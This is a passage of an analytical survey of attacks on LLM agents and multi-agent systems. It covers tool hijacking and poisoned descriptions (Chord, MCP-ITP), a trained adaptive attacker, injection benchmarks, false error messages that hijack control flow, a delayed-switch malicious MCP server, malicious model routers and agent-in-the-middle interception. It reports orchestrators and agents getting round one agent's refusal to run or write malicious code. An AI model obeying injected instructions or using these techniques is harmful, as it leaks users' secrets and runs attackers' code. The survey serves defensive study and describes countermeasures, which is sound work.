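Li and colleagues built a scanner called Chord to find out how many existing tools are open to this attack. Chord attacks a chosen tool automatically in three stages. In the first stage, it generates two hostile tools, one to run before the target and one to run after it. It gives each hostile tool, together with the target, to a fresh test agent, which works through five requests that call for the target. If the agent uses the hostile tool in fewer than three of the five runs, Chord revises the tool's description and tries again. In the second stage, Chord adds arguments that request the target's data and checks whether the data arrives. In the third, it tampers with the target's input or output and checks whether the change takes effect.

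Between October 2024 and March 2025, the researchers collected 281 tools from the two frameworks' public repositories. They could configure and run 66 of them, having left out tools that needed a paid account or elaborate preparation. Chord got a hostile tool into the sequence for 50 of the 66 targets, harvested data from 48 and polluted data in 45. Running before the target was more effective than running after it, with 47 targets affected compared with 35. (The paper gives the harvesting and polluting figures as 72 and 68 per cent. Its introduction seems to apply these to the 50 hijacked tools, but its table of results shows that they are shares of all 66.)

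A target counted as affected if the attack succeeded at least once in five runs. If an agent used a hostile tool only 20 per cent of the time, 67 per cent of tests would include at least one success (1 − 0.8⁵). This low threshold makes little difference to the hijacking result, because the median success rate among affected targets was 100 per cent when the hostile tool ran first. It matters more for polluting, where Chord succeeded in two or more of the five runs for only about half of the affected targets. Targets that Chord failed to attack may still be vulnerable, because a human attacker might find a way that Chord missed. All the tests assume that the developer has already installed the hostile tool.

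The results also varied by model. When the researchers reused the hostile tools from the LangChain tests, agents based on GPT-4o called them before the target in 75.2 per cent of runs, compared with 57.9 per cent for GPT-OSS 120B and 25.9 per cent for Llama-4-Scout. Li and colleagues suggest that weaker models often fail to identify how one tool's output could help with another. Llama-4-Scout also produced many invalid tool calls, so its low figure partly reflects difficulty with the ordinary task. Chord had generated the hostile tools with GPT-4o, which may have favoured that model.

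Altered data can look plausible and still have serious consequences. In one run, a hostile tool replaced Netflix's stock symbol with Nike's. An agent that traded shares could have placed an order based on the wrong company's price.

### From many tools to many agents

Chord tested one agent at a time, with all the tools available to that agent. The same attack can therefore work on any agent with several tools in a multi-agent system, but it cannot directly attach a hostile tool to another agent's tool. In the laptop purchase, the search tool's description enters the researcher's context but not the buyer's, so it cannot lead the buyer to call the search tool before sending an email.

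Giving each agent its own tools does less to prevent harvesting and polluting. The researcher's context contains messages as well as search results, and a tool's schema can define arguments that the researcher fills in from either. Suppose the search tool has an argument for the best offer so far, supposedly to exclude more expensive machines. Once the planner has mentioned Northfield's $1,120 quotation, the researcher may enter it there, which would let the search operator harvest data from the buyer's email tool. False data can travel the other way, as the email address did. Both routes depend on what the agents repeat, and Chord's figures don't measure how often that would happen, because Chord tested each agent alone.

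A similar hijacking step may work between agents. A planner that selects outside agents by their A2A cards relies on text that those agents' owners wrote, just as a model relies on tool descriptions. An owner could describe an agent as a useful check on another agent's work, and the planner might then send it that work. Li and colleagues tested only tools, so how often a planner would do this is unknown.

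## Changing agents' interaction through false tool results and descriptions

The operator of the search server can change what the company's agents tell each other by putting a false fact in a search result, hiding an instruction in a result, or hiding an instruction in the tool's description. Each enters the system through the researcher's context, and the effect on the purchase then depends largely on what the researcher writes to the planner.

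### From the researcher's context to the planner's orders

Suppose a search result contains the false claim that Northfield has stopped repairing its laptops under warranty. The researcher receives this claim in a tool result, next to the page's address. It could report to the planner that a page returned by the search tool makes the claim. It could also state the claim as fact, without mentioning the page, since the planner asked for findings and not a list of pages. The planner would then receive the claim as a statement from another agent, with nothing in the wording to show whether the researcher had checked it.

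Repetition can make the false fact look better supported. If the planner passes the warning to the buyer, and the buyer mentions it in a later report, two agents appear to agree. Suppose each agent is wrong about such facts 10 per cent of the time. If their reports were independent, both would be wrong in only 1 per cent of cases. But if both rely on the same search result, they are either both right or both wrong, so the figure stays at 10 per cent.

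If the researcher cannot carry out an instruction hidden in a result, the instruction has to reach the buyer through the planner. Suppose a page contains an instruction to register on a certain website before asking for a quotation. The researcher reports this as a step in the purchase, the planner adds it to the plan, and the buyer receives it as an order from the planner. Text that began as data on a stranger's page now has the planner's authority, and the buyer's role is to do what the planner asks. (An attacker could also rewrite the planner's message on its way to the buyer, but that requires access to the link between them.)

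The tool's description might instruct the researcher to supply the total budget, supposedly so that the tool can rank its results. The researcher then asks the planner for the figure. Because the planner never sees the description, the request looks like an ordinary question from another agent. Someone who later checks every search result will find nothing wrong with them.

### Evo-Attacker

Many attacks on tool results insert the same prepared text whatever the agents are doing. *Evo-Attacker* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a language model to decide during the run which results to change and how.

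Their attacker controls the tool connection of one agent. It reads each of that agent's tool calls and results, and it can replace up to three results per run. It cannot read the messages between agents or anything inside the agents. But it knows the task, the communication topology and the attacked agent's role, which is more than the operator of a search server would usually know. The attacker wants the whole system to fail, for instance by giving a wrong answer or writing a program that does not compile.

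The attacker can make only three changes, so it has to choose when to use them. Each time the target agent uses its tools, the attacking model searches a memory of earlier successful attacks, retrieves the five most relevant, and judges whether they fit the present situation. It can then attack, search the memory again, or leave the results alone and save its changes for later. If it attacks, it picks one tool call and writes an instruction for altering the result, and a separate step alters the result without changing its format. In the laptop purchase, the attacker might ignore the researcher's first search and falsify a stock level in the second, when the researcher is deciding on its candidates.

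The attacking model finds out only at the end of a run whether the system failed, which reveals little about which of its decisions mattered. Yan and colleagues deal with this by reinforcement learning, a form of training that makes a model's decisions more likely if they lead to a reward. The model attempts the same task eight times. An attempt earns a reward *R* of 1 if the system fails, plus a smaller term for keeping to the required format and the limit on changes. The training method then compares each attempt with the other seven:

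A = (R − mean reward of the eight attempts) / standard deviation of the eight rewards

Every decision in an attempt becomes more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative. If two of the eight attempts succeed, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, ignoring the smaller term. The two successes get an A of about 1.7 and the six failures about −0.6. A pointless change in a successful attempt gets as much credit as the decisive one, but over many tasks pointless changes also appear in failed attempts and lose that credit.

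Yan and colleagues tested three layouts. In the flat layout, three agents share a conversation and another model writes the final answer from it. In the chain, three agents work in a fixed order. The hierarchical layout has seven agents on three levels, with two under each parent. All the agents ran on Qwen3-14B and the attacker on Qwen3-8B, both models from 2025. The tasks came from six test sets, two each for programming, research and using websites. The researchers filled the initial memory with 500 tasks from the shopping simulation WebShop and 50 programming problems from HumanEval, and left all of these out of the evaluation.

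Experiments compared Evo-Attacker with four existing attacks. Forced Output tampers with a tool's result to make the agent produce a particular text or command, and InjecAgent hides instructions in results. Both were designed for single agents. Web Fraud replaces genuine links with malicious ones, and Prompt Infection plants an instruction that agents copy to each other.

Instead of an attack success rate, Yan and colleagues report how far each attack lowered the system's task scores. Averaged over the six test sets, the scores fell by the following number of points:

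| Attack | Flat | Chain | Hierarchical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evo-Attacker | 23.2 | 24.1 | 20.2 |
| Forced Output | 11.9 | 11.5 | 8.0 |
| Prompt Infection | 12.4 | 9.3 | 4.4 |
| Web Fraud | 9.3 | 8.8 | 6.9 |
| InjecAgent | 9.2 | 9.4 | 6.9 |

These averages are rough because the test sets use different scoring methods. Evo-Attacker had the largest effect on every test set in every layout. Its largest effect was on HumanEval in the chain layout, where the share of problems solved fell from 65.8 to 33.3 per cent.

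Agents based on other models were also vulnerable. Their WebShop scores fell from 66.2 to 40.3 with GPT-4o-mini, from 67.1 to 42.6 with Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 54.5 to 23.9 with Llama-3.1-70B and from 64.7 to 19.4 with Ministral-3-8B.

The attacker does not always need the training. With the same memory and planning steps but without the training, GPT-4o-mini as the attacker lowered scores on the web tasks by 23.5 points, compared with 22.3 points for the trained Qwen3-8B.

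### Whether later agents catch simple injections

Yan and colleagues argue that attacks designed for single agents are ineffective in multi-agent systems, because later agents notice that the injected text contradicts its context and discard it. If this were right, adding agents would be a defence against them.

The results support a weaker version of the claim. All four simple attacks did less damage in the hierarchy than in the flat layout, and Prompt Infection lost almost two thirds of its effect, but all four still worked. Forced Output lowered the HumanEval score from 67.5 to 46.3 per cent in the flat layout and from 71.9 to 55.7 per cent in the hierarchy. InjecAgent lowered it by 15.3 points in the flat layout and 11.7 in the hierarchy. Across the programming tasks, Forced Output, a fixed injection, lowered scores by 17.2 points on average. Evo-Attacker without its training, a planner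 that had a memory of past attacks but had not learned to use it, lowered them by only 12.2.

The best evidence that agents correct a single crude change over a long task comes from DeepResearch Bench, a set of long research tasks. Forced Output lowered the score by only 1.5 to 3.5 points, compared with 11.1 to 12.7 for Evo-Attacker. But InjecAgent, which is just as simple, lowered the flat system's score on the same tasks by 8.3 points, from 34.8.

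Another possible reason why the hierarchy resists better, besides agents noticing contradictions, is that the attacker controls the tools of only one agent in seven, compared with one in three in the flat layout. If every agent contributed equally to the answer, the share under attack would fall from 33 to 14 per cent even if no agent noticed anything. Yan and colleagues neither count how often a later agent questions the altered result nor run the same attacks on a single agent, and one of these would be needed to separate the two explanations.

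Task scores may also understate the success of two of the simple attacks, InjecAgent and Prompt Infection, which are designed to make agents carry out an instruction. If an agent emails a file to a stranger and then solves the programming problem correctly, the attack has succeeded but the score stays the same.

### Instructions in results: TAMAS

Kavathekar and colleagues measured compliance with the attacker's instruction directly. Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *TAMAS*, wrote 250 attack cases for teams of four agents in five fields: education, law, finance, healthcare and content generation. The cases cover five types of attack, with ten cases of each type in each field:

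- direct prompt injection, which adds a malicious instruction to the user's request
- impersonation, which adds a claim that the request comes from someone in authority
- indirect prompt injection, through tool results or other outside material
- colluding agents, whose altered profiles make them work together for the attacker
- contradicting agents, which have similar jobs and altered profiles that make them give conflicting information.

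Only indirect prompt injection is an attack through tool results. The other attacks are useful for comparison, but they require access to the user's request or the agents' profiles.

The teams ran in three configurations of AutoGen, Microsoft's framework for multi-agent systems. In Magentic-One, a central orchestrator makes a plan, assigns each step to an agent and tracks progress. In Round Robin, the agents take turns in a fixed order. In Swarm, the current agent chooses the next one. The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, released between 2023 and early 2025. The following table gives the attack success rate in per cent, averaged over the five models.

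| Attack | Magentic-One | Round Robin | Swarm | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonation | 74.4 | 70.0 | 76.4 | 73.6 |
| Direct injection | 80.4 | 68.8 | 53.2 | 67.5 |
| Contradicting agents | 52.8 | 66.4 | 57.2 | 58.8 |
| Indirect injection | 15.6 | 37.6 | 42.4 | 31.9 |
| Colluding agents | 14.8 | 28.0 | 38.4 | 27.1 |

(The researchers call Round Robin the most susceptible to colluding agents, but by their own figures it was Swarm.)

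The central orchestrator did best against instructions in tool results and worst against instructions in the user's request. Kavathekar and colleagues attribute both results to how it plans. An instruction in the request becomes a step in the orchestrator's plan, while one in a tool result arrives after the plan is made, and the orchestrator often ignores it in later planning. GPT-4o obeyed 8 per cent of the indirect injections under Magentic-One, 38 per cent in Swarm and 50 per cent in Round Robin.

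The agents refused in only about 5 per cent of the indirect injection cases, and in 63 per cent the attack failed without a refusal. The second category is meant for systems that intend to do what the attacker wants but fail, though it seems to include cases in which the orchestrator just carried on with its plan. A better model might complete the attacks that these models attempted but failed to carry out. Kavathekar and colleagues similarly ask whether the low success rate comes from a limited ability to follow instructions in this position. However, their attacker also gave the agents a tool for carrying out the malicious action, which a real attacker would have to find among the agents' own tools or get someone to install.

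In an extended version with 300 cases and ten models, Kavathekar and colleagues found that open models such as Mixtral and Qwen3 obeyed instructions in tool results far more often than the GPT and Gemini models. The rates were 39.2 against 15.6 per cent under Magentic-One, and 75.2 against 37.6 per cent in Round Robin. Between the two versions, the rates for indirect injection in the original five models stayed the same, but those for colluding and contradicting agents changed greatly. Contradicting agents succeeded against GPT-4o under Magentic-One in 40 per cent of cases in the first version and 8 per cent in the second, so I would not rely on either figure.

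### Hijacking the control flow

An orchestrator ignores instructions that don't fit its plan, but it has to react to some of what its agents report. If an agent cannot open a file, for instance, the orchestrator needs to find another way. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) shows that an attacker can use such reports to take over a system's control flow, the sequence in which its agents act.

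Multi-agent systems handle both data, which is the content agents produce, and metadata, such as error messages and progress reports, which helps the system decide what to do next. An attacker can write a document that passes for metadata. The run proceeds normally until an agent reads the document, after which the agents carry out actions the attacker chose.

In the simplest example, a user asks to see the contents of a file. The orchestrator sends the request to an agent that reads files. The file contains a program and an error message falsely stating that the file cannot be read until someone runs it. The file-reading agent reports the error. To complete the user's request, the orchestrator asks a different agent, which can run programs, to run the file. The program then gives the attacker control of the user's computer.

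The file-reading agent only reported what it found, and the agent that runs programs only followed the orchestrator's instructions. Computer scientists call this a confused deputy problem, in which a component uses its legitimate powers on behalf of someone who lacks them. The attacker could not give orders to the agent that runs programs, but the orchestrator could, and it trusted the error because one of its own agents had reported it.

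Triedman and colleagues tested AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT. Averaged across models, a malicious web page got these systems to run the attacker's program in 45 to 64 per cent of attempts, depending on the system. The attack succeeded every time against some combinations of model and orchestrator. Earlier forms of indirect prompt injection almost never made the systems run malicious code.

Refusals by individual agents did not always stop the attack. In one CrewAI run, the orchestrator reasoned that running the attacker's file might be unsafe and decided to read it safely instead. It created and read a harmless file, realised that this was not what the user wanted, and then ran the attacker's file. In an AutoGen run, the agent that writes code refused to produce anything malicious. The file-reading agent then wrote a harmful program as an example, with a warning not to run it, and a third agent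 ran it. The additional agents got around the one agent that had refused, whereas Yan and colleagues would expect them to filter out the attack.

These rates are much higher than the 15.6 per cent that TAMAS reports for indirect injection under Magentic-One, even though Triedman and colleagues included that orchestrator in their tests. The models and tasks differ, so the rates are not strictly comparable. A plausible reason for the gap is that a false error message, unlike a stray instruction, concerns the step the orchestrator is working on.

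The security company Trail of Bits rebuilt the attack with Google's Agent Development Kit and added variations. The company's *Hijacking multi-agent systems in your PajaMAS* describes working demonstrations and gives no success rates, so it shows that the attacks can work without showing how often they do. Most of the demonstrations use an orchestrator with two other agents, one that visits web pages and one that runs programs.

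In one demonstration, the web agent has a tool whose name suggests that it makes search results safe to read, so the agent uses it without being asked. The tool works normally until it processes certain content, and then inserts instructions into its result.

In another example, the web agent can store the user's preferences in memory. It visits a page containing a supposed user preference that any program it finds should go directly to the agent that runs programs, and it saves that preference. Nothing harmful happens yet. Later, the user asks about a different page that contains a program, and the web agent passes the program to that agent. The instruction and the harmful program come from separate pages at different times, so neither page alone explains what went wrong.

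Another version of the attack steals data. Between the two visits, the web agent opens a page of medical records, which stay in its context. The last page contains an unfinished program. The web agent completes it with the medical data, and the other agent runs it, which sends the data to the attacker. This is an active attack that aims to learn a secret, like the supplier's questions about the laptop budget.

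Trail of Bits also shows how an attack can use a loop in the communication topology. The agent that runs programs can create web pages, and the web agent can read them and send new programs back. One malicious page contains a program that creates a second page, so the first takeover produces the input for the next. The second page plants the false preference in the web agent's memory. Trail of Bits concludes that adding agents usually multiplies uncertainty and does not make a system more robust.

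### Poisoned descriptions

A hostile tool's description can do harm even if no agent calls the tool. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this variant in *MCP-ITP* and call it implicit tool poisoning. In the attacks that Chord automated, by contrast, the hostile tool had to run to collect or change data.

The attack involves three tools. The user's request would normally lead the agent to call a legitimate tool, such as one that reads files. The attacker wants the agent to do damage with a more powerful legitimate tool, such as one that writes files. The third tool belongs to the attacker. The agent doesn't call it, but its description presents the powerful tool as a necessary part of the job. In the paper's main example, a user asks to read a file and the agent overwrites a key that controls access to the user's machine. The record of tool calls contains only legitimate tools, so it does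 not point to the attacker's server.

MCP-ITP writes these descriptions automatically. DeepSeek-V3 proposes five versions, and Qwen3-32B, acting as the agent, receives several sample requests with each version in its context. A version scores one point for each request on which the agent calls the powerful tool, half a point if the agent calls the poisoned tool itself, and nothing otherwise. It loses points if Qwen3-8B flags it as malicious. The best version goes into the next round with comments on its weaknesses. The process runs for three rounds by default, or fewer if a version scores well enough.

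The researchers tested the results on 548 cases from MCPTox, a benchmark that draws on 45 real MCP servers. The table compares their success rates with those of MCPTox's handwritten descriptions. The years show when the models were released.

| Model | Year | Handwritten (%) | MCP-ITP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2023 | 48.2 | 84.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2024 | 54.0 | 72.5 |
| o1-mini | 2024 | 59.5 | 82.9 |
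| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 44.8 | 78.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2025 | 66.0 | 66.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2025 | 46.0 | 47.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | 2025 | 4.3 | 7.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning on | 2025 | 20.3 | 40.5 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | 2025 | 9.5 | 28.8 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | 2025 | 45.1 | 69.9 |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning off | 2025 | 8.0 | 16.5 |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning on | 2025 | 32.5 | 45.3 |

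Each figure comes from a single run and excludes invalid responses. With 548 cases, chance could easily produce a difference as small as the 0.7 points for DeepSeek-R1.

Reasoning mode, in which the model works through the problem in writing before it acts, made every Qwen3 model much easier to attack. Li, Wang and colleagues also see a trend towards greater vulnerability in more capable models. In their figures, vulnerability rose from Qwen3-8B to Qwen3-32B, but the far larger Qwen3-235B was less vulnerable than Qwen3-32B both with and without reasoning. MCP-ITP had refined its descriptions against Qwen3-32B, which may have raised the attack success rates for that model.

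All the tests used single agents. In a multi-agent system, the attack works only if one agent has both the poisoned description and the powerful tool in its context. The researcher in the laptop purchase can only search, so it has no powerful tool that a poisoned description could make it misuse. If the company gave the buyer a currency converter from the same operator, the converter's description could lead the buyer to send emails it shouldn't, even if the purchase were in dollars and needed no conversion.

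### Deadbugz

A tool's description can also change after a developer has approved the tool. In August 2026, Pillar Security found someone trying to spread an MCP server built to do this. *Deadbugz* (Fogel, 2026) describes the server, called productivity-suite, which has two working tools, one for formatting text and one for summarising it. Once a client has made three tool calls, the server returns different descriptions that instruct the agent to look for passwords, access keys and other sensitive files and to hide this from the user. A short test before installation would show only the harmless descriptions.

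The attacker tried to get the server into other people's software through GitHub pull requests. On 10 August, a single account opened 23 pull requests on unrelated AI and developer projects in 74 minutes. Seventeen added the remote server to a project's MCP settings, four pointed to a hidden program on the user's own machine, and two were entries for tool directories.

When Pillar Security reviewed the proposals, the projects had closed 19 of them, four were still open, and none had been accepted through GitHub's usual procedure. Fogel reports no confirmed victim. Pillar Security connected to the server with harmless requests and saw the descriptions change. This establishes how the attack works, but not whether agents obey the new instructions. Invariant Labs had already demonstrated a delayed change of description in April 2025, with a tool that led an agent to send a user's WhatsApp history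 to an attacker.

In a multi-agent system, the three calls can come from different tasks or agents, as long as the server attributes them to the same client. Two agents could use the formatting tool during routine work, and a third could receive the altered descriptions the next time the client refreshes its tool list.

### Newer models

None of these experiments tested a model released in 2026, so their success rates do not describe the leading companies' current models. Their findings also conflict on whether more capable models are more vulnerable. Trail of Bits states that they are, and in MCP-ITP, reasoning mode made models more vulnerable. But in TAMAS, the GPT and Gemini models resisted instructions in tool results better than the open models did, and Evo-Attacker lowered the scores of GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash less than those of Llama-3.1-70B and Ministral-3-8B.

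Part of the disagreement may arise because a model can have a low attack success rate simply by paying little attention to tool descriptions. When an attack through a description failed on Qwen3-8B without reasoning, the model had usually used the original tool as if the poisoned description were not there. It did so in 66.7 per cent of all cases, compared with 52.7 per cent with reasoning on. A model that pays little attention to descriptions is hard to poison, but probably also bad at using tools. More capable models lose this accidental protection, so they need to recognise that a tool's description should not contain instructions about other tools.

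That skill would not help against a false fact such as the report about Northfield's warranty, which contains no instruction to refuse.

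## Intermediaries that can read or rewrite what agents send

The search server's operator can influence the planner only through what the researcher reports. An intermediary relays messages or calls between other components, so it can read the researcher's report on its way to the planner and deliver a different one.

A multi-agent system can contain several intermediaries. A message service may carry text between agents, and a gateway may stand between agents and their tools. A model router forwards agents' requests to the companies that host language models. Developers use routers to reach many models through one account, switch models when one fails, save money, or get access in regions where a provider does not sell directly.

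### Why encryption does not keep a relay out

Connections between these components normally use Transport Layer Security (TLS), the encryption behind "https" addresses. With TLS, someone who intercepts traffic between two endpoints cannot read the data, or change it without the endpoints noticing.

A company that uses a router sets the router's address as the destination for its model requests, which makes the router an endpoint. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the router ends the client's TLS session, holds the request as plaintext, and opens a separate session to the model's provider. The reply returns the same way. The router can therefore read and alter everything that passes between the client and the provider without breaking the encryption on either connection.

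Checking the router's certificate confirms only that the company has reached the router it chose. The router can still change what the model wrote. The company also may not know how many relays there are. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (Crosley, 2026) describes a developer who buys access from a reseller on the Chinese marketplace Taobao. The reseller uses a larger aggregator, which uses the commercial router OpenRouter, which contacts the model's host. All three relays handle the developer's plaintext, but the developer configured only the first.

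A search server receives only a query, but a router receives the agent's context each time the program runs the model. If the company's three agents share a router, its operator can read the $240,000 ceiling in the planner's context, along with the search results and the suppliers' emails. The router also carries the model's replies, including tool calls. If the buyer's model writes a call to email Northfield for a quotation, the router can replace the address, and the buyer's program will send the email to the new one even though the model and the email tool both worked correctly.

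Reading and rewriting both depend on the router's access to plaintext. Xie and colleagues propose to remove that access by putting the part of the router that handles plaintext into a hardware enclave, a protected area of a processor that the router's operator cannot read or modify. The client checks which program the enclave is running before sending anything. In their tests, this blocked both kinds of attack and added about six milliseconds per request.

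### Payload injection and secret exfiltration

*Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou and colleagues, April 2026) is the first systematic study of malicious routers. It divides their attacks into two core classes.

In payload injection, an active attack, the router rewrites a tool call after the model has produced it and before the agent's program receives it. The tool's name and the format stay valid. For example, a command that installs a program might now fetch it from the attacker's website. In one variant, the router changes the name of a software package so that the agent installs one the attacker controls.

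Secret exfiltration is a passive attack in which the router forwards everything unchanged but copies any passwords, access keys or other secrets it finds. If the operator later uses a stolen key to log in to an account, that is a separate, active attack on the account.

### What 428 routers did

Liu and colleagues bought access to 28 routers from Taobao, the second-hand marketplace Xianyu and shops hosted on Shopify, and collected 400 free ones from public communities. According to Crosley, who worked from the study's full text, they ran a coding agent through each router on tasks that required shell commands, software installations and file changes. They ran every returned tool call in an isolated sandbox to watch for unexpected connections and file changes. They counted a router as injecting code only if it had rewritten a call into an attacker-controlled command or package.

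| Behaviour | Paid (28) | Free (400) |
|---|---|---|
| Injected malicious code into a tool call | 1 | 8 |
| Handled a planted cloud key that someone later used | 0 | 17 |
| Handled a planted key to a cryptocurrency wallet that someone later emptied | 0 | 1 |

Two of the eight free routers injected code only under certain conditions, so a short test could have missed it. Other routers may also have injected code under conditions that the tests never met.

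The malicious share was 3.6 per cent among paid routers (one of 28) and 2 per cent among free ones, but a single paid case is too little to compare the two groups. Even if the 28 were a random sample, the true share of malicious paid routers could be between 0.1 and 18 per cent. The sample came mostly from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities and excluded routers that large companies run for their own staff.

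Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What the Middleman Delivers*, later tested 20 relays that offered GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5 and accepted card or PayPal payments. They confirmed no injection in 3,332 responses. This is consistent with the earlier result, because if 2.1 per cent of relays injected code, as in the sample of 428, a group of 20 would contain no such relay about 65 per cent of the time. Wu and colleagues also sent single requests without credentials and never ran the returned commands, so they may have missed attacks that depend on a working agent. Four relays returned tool calls even though the request had switched tools off. None did so in a second round 11 to 18 days later, and the researchers do not accuse the operators of malice.

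An honest operator can also end up relaying traffic through someone else's machines. Liu and colleagues set up deliberately weak relays as decoys on 20 internet domains and 20 other addresses, and strangers found them and built them into working routes. The decoys processed about two billion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and exposed 99 credentials across 440 sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In 401 of these sessions, the agent ran tool calls without asking for approval, so a malicious relay could have run commands on those users' machines with a simple injection.

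Attackers can also take over a router's software. In March 2026, malicious code got into LiteLLM, a widely used open-source router. According to Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer*, the code could access every request and response that the affected systems handled.

### Why planted keys miss some thefts

The cloud keys in the study were canary credentials, working keys that nobody has a legitimate reason to use. The researchers sent them through a router. If someone used a key, the cloud provider's records showed it, so the researchers knew the key had leaked.

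A copied key triggers the alarm only when someone uses it. Copying leaves no trace in the cloud provider's or the agent's records, so an operator who stores the key, recognises it as a trap or sells it after the study ends goes unnoticed. The figure of 17 is therefore a minimum. If one in four copied keys was used during the study, 17 uses would mean 68 copied keys, but the study cannot establish the real proportion. It also cannot always establish who took a key, because a relay further along the route may have read it too. The 17 are therefore routes on which a key leaked, not necessarily 17 dishonest operators.

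Such an alarm would not work for most secrets in a multi-agent system. For example, a supplier who learned the laptop ceiling from a router could use it without logging in anywhere.

### Three defences on the client's side

Liu and colleagues tested three defences that a user can install without help from the router or the model's provider. The results below, as Crosley reports them, come from commands the researchers generated for the tests, not from real traffic.

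| Defence | Altered commands | Altered package names | Conditional injection | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gate | 100% blocked | 100% blocked | Not measured | 1.0% |
| Anomaly screening | 89.0% flagged | 50.0% flagged | 50.9% flagged | 6.7% |
| Append-only log | Recorded only | Recorded only | Recorded only | None |

The policy gate refuses any shell command that downloads from a website or installs a package outside an approved list. It did best, but in a further test, an attacker who knew about the gate got past it every time. The gate also needs the list of packages, because a gate that checks only websites would miss an altered package name. Crosley points out that one passage in the study describes such a gate.

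Anomaly screening scores each tool call for suspicious features, but its false alarms would be a burden in practice. If one tool call in 1,000 were altered, then among 100,000 calls the screening would flag 89 of the 100 altered ones and about 6,700 unaltered ones, so only one alarm in 76 would be real. With the false-alarm rate limited to 1 per cent, the screening caught 43.5 per cent of the altered commands and almost none of the altered package names.

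The log stores each request and response, at about 1.26 kilobytes per entry. It doesn't prevent attacks, but a user who later distrusts a router can use it to find out which sessions and secrets passed through that router.

In *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested similar protections on agents doing programming tasks. They wrote 400 malicious tool calls and had a router insert each one into three tasks, for 1,200 runs per configuration. Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode blocked none of the calls. Some of the tested settings included an automatic review, but its requests went through the same router. The researchers left out Claude Code's default setting, in which a person approves individual steps, so the result applies to agents that work largely unsupervised.

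An approved list of websites and packages stopped only 31 to 44 per cent of these calls, compared with 100 per cent in the earlier study. The choice of attacks probably explains much of the gap. Liu and colleagues tested the list on downloads and installations, which are what it checks. Fu and colleagues also inserted faulty code and harmful changes to files, which may involve neither a website nor a package. A separate model, which the client contacted without going through the router, reviewed each call and stopped 39 to 64 per cent.

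For the laptop purchase, a list of approved supplier addresses would stop the router from redirecting the buyer's email, but the router could still change 200 laptops to 2,000 in the body. To detect every such change, the client would need proof of what the model originally wrote, such as a signature from the model's provider. Defences of this kind don't stop the router from stealing secrets in the request, because it reads them before the model replies.

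### Agent-in-the-Middle

A router sits between an agent and its model, but an attacker can also sit between agents. *Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes such an attack, Agent-in-the-Middle (AiTM), which intercepts all messages addressed to one victim agent and replaces them with the attacker's text. The attacker cannot change the agents, their tools or the messages between other agents. The attacker knows the task, but not the communication topology or which models the agents use.

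The attacker's text comes from a language model of its own, which writes a new instruction each time somebody sends the victim a message:

I(t) = A(I(t − 1), M(t), G)

Here *A* is the attacking model, *M(t)* the messages it has just intercepted, *G* its goal and *I(t − 1)* its previous instruction. The model uses the intercepted messages to judge how well the previous instruction has worked, then adapts the next one to that result and to the victim's role. If the planner were the victim, the attacking model could read the researcher's report of three laptops, replace it with a claim that only one is available, and answer the planner's doubts in the next message.

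He, Lin and colleagues gave the attack two kinds of goal. In the targeted version, the goal was to make the system produce a particular output. For multiple-choice questions in biology and physics, this was the letter four places after the correct answer, such as F instead of B. For the programming sets HumanEval and MBPP, it was code with an added function that scans the names of the user's files. In the denial-of-service version, the goal was to make the system refuse the task. The agents and the attacker normally ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

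The researchers used two frameworks (AutoGen and Camel) and four layouts. The chain and the fully connected layout had three agents each. The tree had two parents with two children each, and the random layout had four agents with new links for every task. The table gives the attack success rates for AutoGen as percentages.

| Goal and task | Chain | Tree | Fully connected | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
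| Shifted answer, biology | 93.1 | 40.7 | 43.9 | 51.5 |
| Shifted answer, physics | 87.6 | 45.4 | 50.9 | 40.8 |
| Added function, HumanEval | 95.2 | 90.4 | 96.3 | 82.6 |
| Added function, MBPP | 96.9 | 90.5 | 92.4 | 76.8 |
| Refusal, biology | 96.3 | 93.7 | 94.9 | 89.2 |
| Refusal, physics | 90.1 | 79.5 | 89.4 | 70.8 |
| Refusal, HumanEval | 86.5 | 83.9 | 87.3 | 84.9 |
| Refusal, MBPP | 85.9 | 74.1 | 87.8 | 65.8 |

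With Camel, the rates ranged from 48.7 to 99.3 per cent. Few of the successes with shifted answers can be due to chance, because the questions offer only options A to D and an unattacked system has no reason to answer F.

The layout mattered most for the shifted answers. Other agents can see that F is not an option, and they can object if the layout lets them discuss the question. An added function leaves the rest of the program working, so other agents have less reason to reject it.

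These rates come from the most persuasive of three versions of the attack, in which the attacking model claims expertise, cites evidence and insists. With the least persuasive version, success on shifted biology answers fell from 40.7 to 19.5 per cent in the tree and from 43.9 to 13.6 per cent in the fully connected layout.

He, Lin and colleagues also attacked two ready-made systems that write software. MetaGPT, which works as a chain, added the attacker's function in 75.7 to 100 per cent of cases, whichever agent was the victim. In ChatDev, the attack never succeeded through the chief executive or chief product officer agents, but it succeeded in 45 to 56 per cent of cases through the chief technology officer and in 60 to 69 per cent through the programmer. ChatDev sets a goal and an output for each phase of the work, and only the chief technology officer and the programmer take part in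 the phase that produces code. An instruction to add a function has little effect in a phase whose output is a product decision.

### MAST: small changes over several rounds

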